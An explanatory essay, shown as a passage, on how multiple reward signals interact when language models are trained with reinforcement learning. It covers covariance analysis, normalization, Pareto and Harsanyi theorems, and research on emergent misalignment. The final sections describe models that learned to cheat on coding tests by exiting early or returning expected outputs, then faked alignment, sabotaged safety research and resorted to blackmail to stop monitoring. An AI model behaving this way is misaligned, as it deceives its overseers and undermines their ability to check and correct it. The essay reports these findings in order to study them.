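p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)],

where s̄ is the average score. Answers that score above average become more likely. Multiplying by r(y) and adding up over answers gives the change in the average reward:

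E⁺[r] − E[r] ≈ η (E[rs] − E[r] s̄) = η Cov(r, s).

To first order, a reward therefore rises if it covaries positively with the combined score over the model's own answers, and falls if the covariance is negative. With many prompts, the covariance is an average over them. If s is a weighted sum of rewards, then

Cov(rᵢ, s) = w₁Cov(rᵢ, r₁) + … + w_KCov(rᵢ, r_K).

One of these terms is wᵢ times the variance of rᵢ, which is never negative. A reward can fall only if its negative covariances with the other rewards outweigh that term.

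Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. One is accurate but long, and the other is short but wrong. Accuracy has a weight of 0.3 and brevity a weight of 0.7.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and long | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

The average accuracy is 0.5, the average score is 0.5 and the average of their product is 0.15. The covariance is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.1, so a step with η = 0.1 lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Every further step makes the wrong answer more likely, until the model almost always gives it.

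Now suppose the model can also give a short, accurate answer. It starts out giving this answer 20% of the time and each of the other two 40% of the time. The new answer gets the maximum score of 1, so training eventually makes the model give it almost every time. At the start, though, the covariance between accuracy and the score is −0.04, and accuracy falls from 60% to 57% before it recovers. If the model starts out giving the best answer only 0.1% of the time, accuracy first falls from 50% to about 5%. A reward can therefore fall for much of a training run even when one answer would maximize every reward.

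### How often rewards interfere

Lu and Jiang trained three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Each answer received three rewards. Accuracy required the correct final result, clarity required a marked result and signs of step-by-step structure, and conciseness required the answer to be shorter than the average training answer so far. They tried their own method and nine existing ways of combining the objectives, including an equally weighted sum, MGDA and smooth Tchebycheff scalarization.

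In 19 of the 30 runs, one objective fell well below its peak while another improved, and the one that fell was always accuracy. To check whether reinforcement learning itself was unstable, Lu and Jiang also trained one of the models on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it was trained on the equally weighted sum. The two runs were close early on, at 0.51 and 0.47, but the jointly trained model then lost much more of its accuracy as its answers shrank to 113 tokens. Both runs still finished far above the starting accuracy of 0.02, so interference removed only part of the gain.

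Other tasks had net losses. When a model learned to summarize news articles, its summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their coverage of the reference summary's wording fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while "faithfulness", the share of their wording that appeared in the reference, rose from 0.155 to 0.794. A four-token summary can easily score well on faithfulness. On a set of short programming problems, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 and the pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424.

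The choice of model mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Of the 19 runs with interference, 18 used the two models from the Qwen2.5 family. With the third model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. Larger models differed in the same way. Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 while its answers shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650, but Ministral-8B's accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.51 as its answers shortened to about 100 tokens.

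Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall when a model assigns little probability to the best answer, much as in the example with three answers. Their convergence theorem also depends on how the gradients for different tokens combine, and calculating this for real models takes too much computation. The theorem may therefore explain why models differ, but nobody has used it to predict which ones will show interference.

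### Declines the law does not predict

The covariance law correctly identified one declining objective. On an instruction-following test, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of training prompts, and helpfulness fell slightly while constraint following improved. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. The programming pass rate and the summaries' coverage also declined despite positive average covariances.

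Lu and Jiang attribute these mismatches to the law being local, meaning that it describes a single small step. That explanation seems incomplete, because if the covariance stayed positive throughout, each sufficiently small step would raise the reward. The declines must also involve something the idealized step leaves out, such as steps that are too large, a gap between training and test prompts, or the fact that a network can't change the probability of each answer independently.

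Gradient conflict does not explain them either, because the cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly non-negative throughout training. Neither of these first-order measures was therefore a reliable warning sign.

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, accuracy ended with 74% of the total weight. Final accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. COVER did not prevent the collapse of the summaries. Coverage lost nearly half its value within ten steps, before its weight had risen much.

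### How normalization changes the weights

A reward's covariance with the score depends on how much each reward varies, as well as on the weights. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, points out that when an algorithm adds up the rewards before normalizing, those with high variance can dominate. Suppose a judge's score and a style score have equal weights, but their standard deviations across a group of answers are 0.3 and 0.05. A typical difference in the judge's score then counts six times as much as a typical difference in the style score.

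The *GDPO* rule removes this effect by normalizing each reward before summing, which changes the effective weight from wᵢ to wᵢ/σᵢ, where σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation. The paper gives an example with two groups, each containing two answers scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. The first answer earns neither reward in both groups, while the second earns one reward in the first group and both in the second. Normalizing the sum gives the two answers −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups. Normalizing each reward first gives the same values in the first group but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, so earning both rewards produces a stronger update.

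Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies rare failures. Suppose eight of sixteen answers are correct and all but one stay within a length limit. The standard deviations are 0.5 for accuracy and 0.24 for length. With equal nominal weights, breaking the length limit lowers an answer's score about twice as much as being wrong. If all sixteen answers stay within the limit, length has no effect.

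This normalization does not solve the problem of easy rewards. *GDPO* describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. With either kind of normalization, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The limit was easy to satisfy. A smaller model trained with either algorithm reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy temporarily fell.

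Changing the reward worked better than changing its weight. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the model trained with GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME instead of 53.1%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. This helps accuracy because a short, wrong answer no longer earns anything for brevity. In the two-answer example, that answer's score falls from 0.7 to 0, and the covariance between accuracy and the score becomes +0.075, even though brevity still has the larger weight.

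### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Researchers often test these methods on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to build a bomb, for example, detailed instructions are helpful but dangerous, and a refusal is the reverse.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts CAGrad to direct preference optimization. Its method, RACO, uses one set of preferred and rejected answers for each objective. In a language model, CAGrad's correction for the objective that gains least can favor one the developer considers less important, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it. For example, if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad proposes correction shares of 0.3 and 0.7, RACO keeps the first share at 0.3 and reduces the second to 0.2. The less important objective then makes up 40%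 of the mixture that forms the correction, instead of 70%.

Chen and colleagues trained four models with 4 billion parameters on preferences about safety-related prompts. RACO generally reached better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than a weighted loss or another method that uses no reward model. When harmlessness had a high weight, RACO's answers were slightly less harmless than some alternatives but much more helpful. In that setting, a judging model that prioritized harmlessness rated the alternatives higher in several comparisons.

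The theory behind RACO does not explain this advantage. Chen and colleagues prove that the method can converge only to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, which are also the points where ordinary training on that loss can stop. RACO may reach a better one of these points, or make more progress in a limited number of steps, but it cannot reach compromises that are unavailable to training on a weighted sum.

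*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes GAPO, which rescales the gradients and then, like MGDA, looks for their shortest weighted average. The paper reports that GAPO gave a 7-billion-parameter model the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods compared, which included training on either reward alone and MGDA without rescaling.

A more recent comparison suggests that unequal gradient sizes matter more than conflict. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, ORPG, partly evens out the sizes of gradients that agree and uses PCGrad's projection on those that conflict. Averaged over three sets of prompts, GDPO improved on GRPO by only 0.07 points in helpfulness and 0.02 in harmlessness, while ORPG beat the best alternative by 0.42 and 0.45 points respectively.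 They found that most of the gain over simpler versions of their method came from adjusting gradients that agreed. Because ORPG did better on both objectives, the other models had not reached the Pareto front after their 100 training steps. The gap between methods therefore came from inefficient training rather than from a necessary trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

The evidence for dynamic weighting comes from other tasks. Lu and colleagues' method, which shifted weight from conciseness to accuracy during mathematics training, raises a reward's weight when its gradient is large or points in the same direction as the others. It also achieved better trade-offs than fixed weights on database code that had to return correct results and resist attacks through malicious input. On Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, shorter answers came with lower accuracy and the method helped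 little. In Lu and Jiang's later MATH-500 experiment, a model trained with dynamic weights finished at 0.361, almost the same as one trained with equal fixed weights.

### Qualities that no reward measures

The covariance law also applies to qualities that have no reward. Such a quality has zero weight, so its own variance doesn't contribute to its change. It rises or falls according to its covariance with the qualities that training rewards.

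*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a more pessimistic case. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the objective given to an AI system includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs among all the attributes. The paper proves that if optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective.

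One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The system's objective includes only the first two attributes, which start at 1 each, while the other two start at 7 each. As the system shifts resources toward the first two, its objective improves throughout. The true value rises from 16 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when the first two equal 7.07 and the others are zero.

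Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss of true value can be unlimited. This requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that, for any given level, the states with true value above it form a bounded set.

Lu and Jiang's runs with a single reward provide a small test of what happens to omitted qualities in a language model.

| Reward | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Tokens per answer |
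|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

Training on conciseness alone produced two-token answers that were never correct, as the theorem would suggest. Training on clarity alone raised accuracy to about 0.48 before it fell to 0.134, as in the recommendation example. But training on accuracy alone greatly improved clarity and halved the length of the answers. The theorem assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources, but writing out the steps may help a model reach the right result. These runs used simple rules to measure quality, so they provide little evidence about properties that are harder to check, such as honesty.

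A reward can also fail to measure the quality it is named for. In another of Lu and Jiang's experiments, the harmlessness score was 0.999 before training and did not decline. But the classifier detected toxic language, not whether the model complied with dangerous requests. Politely worded harmful instructions could have received a nearly perfect score, so the stable score was not evidence that the model stayed safe.

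Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a person can avoid the loss by revising the objective as the state of the world changes. Another approach is to limit how far the system optimizes an incomplete objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several that discuss this approach. Stopping early would have preserved most of the accuracy in the clarity run, but only someone measuring accuracy would have known when to stop.

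### Why the weights do not show which signal dominates

A reward's influence on the trained model depends on its weight, how much it varies, how easy it is to earn, how it covaries with the other rewards, and which answers the model starts with. A reward weighted 0.7 therefore does not necessarily have more influence than one weighted 0.3. In the length experiment, halving a weight changed almost nothing.

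A model's behavior can change greatly even when the relative weights of its rewards within each prompt stay the same. *GDPO* reports an experiment in which a model learned to call software tools, with a format reward between 0 and 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. With GRPO, 76% of the model's test outputs had the correct format, but without the division by the group's standard deviation, none did. This may be because the division enlarges the updates from groups whose answers differ only in format, since the rewards in those groups have a small spread.

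When a model acts over many steps, the frequency of each reward matters as well as its size. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can make it optimal to stay there forever. For example, a reward of 1 at every step averages more per step than a reward of 20 once every hundred steps, so the best behavior is to keep collecting the smaller reward.

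The weights are therefore weak evidence about how a model will trade one value for another. A developer can learn more by tracking each reward separately, including its covariance with the combined score, and by testing the trained model on prompts where every answer sacrifices at least one value.

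## Does an efficient trade-off amount to having one goal?

Even if the reward weights poorly predict a trained model's trade-offs, the model might have its own fixed exchange rate between values. Theorems from reinforcement learning and economics show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that trades off several objectives efficiently acts as if it maximized a single weighted sum. A model on the Pareto front may therefore seem to have a single goal.

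### Efficient policies and weighted sums

A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated choice. At each step, an agent is in some state and takes an action. The state and action together determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Its return is the total reward it collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If there are several kinds of reward, each policy has a vector of expected returns, one for each kind.

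An agent can choose between two policies at random, as in Hu and colleagues' remedy of keeping two trained networks, so the achievable vectors form a convex set. By the earlier hyperplane argument, every Pareto-optimal policy then maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves a stronger result for processes with finitely many states and actions, one shared discount factor and a nonzero chance of starting in each state. The achievable vectors form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and each corner can be reached by a deterministic policy. Every point on the polytope's Pareto front maximizes a weighted sum with all weights positive, whereas some points on a curved front require a weight of zero.

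The argument depends on randomization. Without it, weighted sums can miss efficient options, as they missed (4, 4) in the earlier choice among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a similar example. Once the agent can toss a coin to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10), (4, 4) is no longer Pareto optimal. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) points out that randomizing has no such benefit when there is only one objective.

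The result also covers agents that combine their objectives in ways other than a weighted sum. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers any formula that improves whenever one of K long-run averages improves and the others stay the same. The best policy under such a formula is Pareto optimal, and a mixture of at most K deterministic policies achieves it. That policy therefore also maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives.

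These proofs apply to an agent that can follow any policy. A network of limited size may be unable to represent the necessary mixture, in which case weighted sums can again miss some efficient compromises.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum from assumptions about preferences. His theorem concerns a group of individuals who compare prospects, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Each individual's preferences, and those of the group as a whole, must satisfy four axioms:

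- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided the alternative is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

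Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility function, and the utility of a prospect is the expected utility of its outcomes. Harsanyi added one condition that links the individuals to the group, Pareto indifference. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, the group must be indifferent too. The group's utility V is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant:

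V = c + w₁V₁ + … + w_KV_K.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example about fruit, simplified here. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. In one coin toss, heads gives both of them their fruit and tails gives them nothing. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and tails gives Bob his strawberry. Each person has a 50% chance of fruit either way, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and so is the group. If the group's utility is zero when nobody gets anything, this means that

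½V(apple, strawberry) = ½V(apple, nothing) + ½V(nothing, strawberry).

The value of giving fruit to both people is therefore the sum of the values of giving it to each. If Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 30% chance of a banana, and Bob gets nothing in either case, the group is indifferent too. V(apple, nothing) is therefore 30% of V(banana, nothing). In general, the group's value for what Ann gets is a constant multiple of her utility, and that constant is her weight.

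Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights. Ensuring that they are all positive requires the group to also prefer any prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the theorem also assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. But the Pareto conditions need not hold exactly. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if violations stay within a bound ε, the group's utility is never more than ε/2 away from a weighted sum.

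In mixed training, the individuals correspond to the training rewards and the group corresponds to the model. A model whose choices satisfied all the conditions would have fixed exchange rates between the rewards. But the theorem gives no reason to expect training to produce such a model.

### Is one number enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. The reward is a scalar (a single number), which they note can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They distinguish their proposal from co-author Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward.

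Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that general intelligence needs vector rewards, which keep the objectives separate. They argue that weighted sums miss some compromises and that no scalar can represent a strict order of priorities. An agent with separate rewards can also learn about objectives that don't currently matter to it, and adapt quickly if its priorities change. The argument about missed compromises no longer applies if the agent can randomize and only its average returns matter. The adaptation argument still applies in that case, but it concerns what an agent should learn from, not whether its current behavior fits a single objective.

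Other limits apply to Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In a simpler version, an agent passes through two states and should take action a in one and action b in the other, in either order. If both orders are optimal, a and b must be equally good in each state. But then taking a twice or b twice is also optimal, so no Markov reward makes only the acceptable policies optimal. Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they found some sets that no Markov reward could express.

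This limitation matters less for language models, because their state normally includes all the text so far and many graders score the finished answer. For example, a reward based only on the current word could not express the preference that a document use either British or American spelling throughout, but a reward based on the whole text can.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single reward can reproduce a complete ranking of policies based on several returns only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those returns. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out strict priorities, constraints and maximizing the lowest return.

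| Policy | Average scores | Equally weighted average | Lower of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First extreme | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Second extreme | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |
| Balanced option | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between the extremes | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |

The coin toss is better than both of the policies it mixes when each is judged by the lower of its averages. No scalar reward can rank the coin toss above both, because its expected return is the average of theirs.

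This is consistent with the polytope result, which concerns only the best policies. The coin toss is optimal under both rules, although it ties with the extremes under equal weights. The two rules rank the other policies differently, and equal weights put the extremes above the balanced option. Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking important because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy.

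Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. Preferences over histories must satisfy the four axioms above and a fifth one about time. Together, these make the utility of an experience t followed by a history h equal to

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The experience adds a fixed amount and multiplies the value of whatever follows by a fixed factor. The task with actions a and b violates the fifth axiom, because the better second action depends on the first. Without that axiom, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history.

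An agent's preferences can violate independence when it has a constraint. Suppose an agent maximizes its average first score but requires an average of at least 3 on the second. It prefers (4, 4) to (10, 0) because (10, 0) breaks the limit. If we mix each option equally with (0, 10), the averages become (2, 7) and (5, 5). Both meet the limit, so the agent now prefers the mixture that contains (10, 0).

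The dispute is therefore about whether every goal has to satisfy the axioms. An engineer who wants a system to stay within a safety limit has an intelligible goal, even if it violates the independence axiom. The theorems show what a person gives up by rejecting an axiom, but not that a trained model satisfies it.

### Average outcomes and the average value of outcomes

Pareto optimality in these theorems concerns average returns, which may not be what matters. If G is the vector of returns from one run and u measures how good a vector is, an agent could maximize either

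u(E[G]) or E[u(G)].

Researchers call the value of the average outcome, u(E[G]), the scalarized expected return. The average value of the outcomes, E[u(G)], is the expected scalarized return. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a company that processes thousands of videos and a patient who is treated once. The company can judge its system by average speed and power use, but the patient cares about the value of a single outcome.

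Both formulas give the same result if u is a weighted sum, but they can disagree if u is the lower of two scores. The coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has an average outcome of (5, 5), which has a value of 5. But the lower score is 0 however the coin lands, so the average value of the outcomes is 0. The balanced option has a value of 4 under either formula.

Each formula violates a different one of Harsanyi's assumptions. An agent that maximizes the value of the average outcome violates independence, because it prefers the coin toss to both extremes. An agent that maximizes the average value satisfies independence but violates the Pareto condition, because it chooses the balanced option even though the coin toss has a higher average on both scores. This second agent has one goal, since it ranks all outcomes by their lower score, but its policy is not Pareto optimal. A model can therefore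 have one goal without being efficient in the theorems' sense.

An agent that acts over several steps could also apply u to the reward at each step. Suppose it chooses between the same options twice, without discounting.

| Policy | Value of the average total | Average value of the total | Sum of the values at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once and take that extreme twice | 10 | 0 | 0 |
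| Take one extreme, then the other | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Take the balanced option twice | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The alternating policy has to store its first choice. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that the best action can depend on past rewards when u is not a weighted sum.

Sometimes all three criteria matter. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that schedules workers to handle toxic substances. A large dose in one day can cause immediate injury, while a high monthly total or a high average over several months can cause other kinds of harm. Judging a schedule by only one criterion ignores some of the harm.

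### When rewards have different time horizons

*A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that most research on multiple objectives uses the same discount factor for all of them. Pitis shows that when the discount factors differ, the relative weights of the rewards change over time. If reward i starts with weight wᵢ and discount factor γᵢ, its weight t steps ahead is wᵢγᵢᵗ. For two rewards with equal initial weights and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the weight of the second relative to the first is (0.5/0.9)ᵗ, which is about 5% at five steps ahead.

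In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. A plan's value is the sum of its play and work returns.

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

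The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent resets both rewards to their original weights tomorrow, it makes the same calculation and plays again. By repeating this every day, it ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no Markov reward solves this problem in general. Suppose a combined reward had its own discount factor γ, satisfied Harsanyi's conditions and never led the agent to reverse its plans. Then w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ. If neither weight is zero, γ must equal both γ₁ and γ₂, which is impossible when they differ.

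The agent can avoid the problem by carrying its changed weights forward. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Always working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. This makes its policy depend on its history. A policy that ignored history and played at random half the time would have the same play return of 0.5, but a work return of 1.5 instead of 2.7.

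This agent has a single ranking of possible futures but no constant exchange rate between its goals. A researcher who measured its choices on different days could mistake the changing rate for a conflict between goals. One drawback of the ranking is that the agent's preferences on the first day control its choices on every later day. Pitis suggests letting their influence fade, which makes the agent somewhat less consistent. When every reward scores the same finished answer, the rewards have the same time horizon, so the problem mainly concerns agents that act over many steps.

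### Describing, representing and applying a weighted sum

Saying that a model maximizes a weighted sum could mean that the sum describes its behavior, that the model represents the sum, or that it would apply the sum in new situations.

The theorems support only the claim that a policy can be described as having one goal, and only for policies that are efficient over the trained objectives. Real networks often fall short of the Pareto front, and a dominated policy does not maximize any sum of those objectives with positive weights. If we can invent a new reward instead of combining the trained ones, we can describe almost any behavior as maximizing it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does this for a deterministic policy without memory by assigning a reward of +1 to the action the policy takes and −1 to any other. Silver and colleagues accept that a suitably chosen reward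 can encode any behavior, but they intend their hypothesis to be much stronger than that.

Even an accurate description may not determine the weights. In the earlier variant with a balanced option of (6, 6), that option was best under a range of weights, so a model that chose it could have any exchange rate in that range, or none.

The claim about representation is true only if the model contains a mechanism that compares the objectives. A model with separate habits for mathematics and chat can earn the highest weighted reward without such a mechanism. Vamplew and colleagues point out that evolution selects for reproductive fitness alone, yet animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. Salt intake alone depends on several signals, including taste and the concentration of the blood. They use these examples to argue for vector rewards, but the examples also show that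 selection by a single measure can produce an agent with several drives.

Weights that fit an agent's choice in one situation can mispredict its choice in a new one. Suppose an agent maximizes the product of its two average scores. When it can mix the extremes (10, 0) and (0, 10), it tosses a fair coin between them and averages (5, 5), which fits equal weights. If the extremes become (20, 0) and (0, 10), it still tosses a fair coin and averages (10, 5). This is also efficient, but it fits only weights that count the second score twice as much as the first. An agent with equal weights would always choose (20, 0).

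If both situations count toward the same totals, the agent's choices are no longer efficient. Together they give (15, 10), while choosing (0, 10) in the old situation and (20, 0) in the new one would give (20, 10). Training on both situations at once could therefore push the agent toward a single exchange rate. This is a good reason to expect varied training to make a model's trade-offs more consistent, but only across situations that contribute to the trained totals.

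In a related result, Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. As the earlier example of features A and B showed, models with equal training losses can also behave differently on new prompts.

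## Do a signal's effects stay in the setting where it was applied?

Training can also change how a model behaves in settings where nobody scored it. Multi-task theory measures the effect of one task on another as a difference between losses:

transfer from j to i = Lᵢ(trained without j) − Lᵢ(trained with j).

A positive value means that task j helped task i. The results for K tasks fill a K-by-K table, which shows a change in behavior only if one of the tasks measures it. For example, a table of mathematics, coding and chat scores would not show that a model had become willing to blackmail someone. Since 2025, researchers have found changes of this kind after very narrow training.

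### From insecure code to general misconduct

Betley and colleagues reported the first well-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

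Two control data sets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made models broadly misaligned in the original tests. Because the second control contained all the same insecure code, the code alone can't explain the misalignment.

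The effect also occurs outside programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect answers in any field caused broad misalignment, while correct ones did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers had a similar effect, although a reward carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues infer that the model may already have had a representation of general misbehavior that training strengthened.

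The rate of harmful answers varies greatly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trained an open 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, and 4.5% of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found the effect to be broad but uneven across questions.

### The same reward with a different instruction

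Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2025, using coding environments from the company's own reinforcement learning in which a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes the results. Models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The study also tested inoculation prompting, in which the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) describes cheating as acceptable. Models trained this way still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned.

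Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave the model 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. It learned to exit before the tests ran or to return the expected outputs directly, and by the end of training it cheated almost every time. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, including how often the model resorted to blackmail or other misconduct to stop a new monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for breaking financial rules. The models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with a prompt that called cheating "aligned behavior" scored about as low as those that had never learned to cheat.

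Other attempts had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues repeated the Anthropic study on other open models and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, according to Jose and Stastny. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with real coding tasks, a model that learned to cheat became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

In the successful cases, any given answer earned the same reward with or without the extra instruction. The instruction changed the prompt, and therefore which computations each policy-gradient update strengthened. Two models can both learn to cheat for reward and still behave differently elsewhere, and the weights on the rewards cannot explain the difference. One could treat the two prompts as two tasks, but multi-task theory doesn't explain why this difference in wording should affect a model's tendency to blackmail.

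### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. In pretraining, a network learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters because it has to predict their text. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the model responds to users. Training the model to give a particular answer to a prompt makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer, so we can predict the training's effects by asking what that character is like.

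In its simplest form, this is Bayes' rule:

P(character | prompt, answer) ∝ P(character) · P(answer | prompt, character).

Suppose the Assistant is initially 99% likely to be a careful programmer and 1% likely to be a saboteur. A careful programmer writes unrequested flawed code 1% of the time, and a saboteur does so 50% of the time. One example of unrequested flawed code raises the probability of a saboteur to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for flawed code and both characters would supply it half the time, the probability stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating.

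The model's predictions differ from those of two earlier views. The first is that training favors what tasks share, so a signal spreads through shared components. In that view's toy model, training on one task puts half of the learned output into the shared part, which then affects every other setting. If a request for flawed code adds another part that also learns, the shared part's portion falls to one third, so the effect should spread less but not disappear. The second view is that a large network need not compromise, so it can confine each behavior to its own context.

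| Training data | Shared components | Separate contexts | Persona selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested flawed code | Spreads through shared parts | Affects only coding | Spreads wherever a malicious character would act differently |
| The same code on request | Spreads somewhat less | Affects only coding | Hardly spreads |
| Flawed code and good conversation | Partly cancels in the shared part | Affects only coding | Unclear, since no single simple character fits both |

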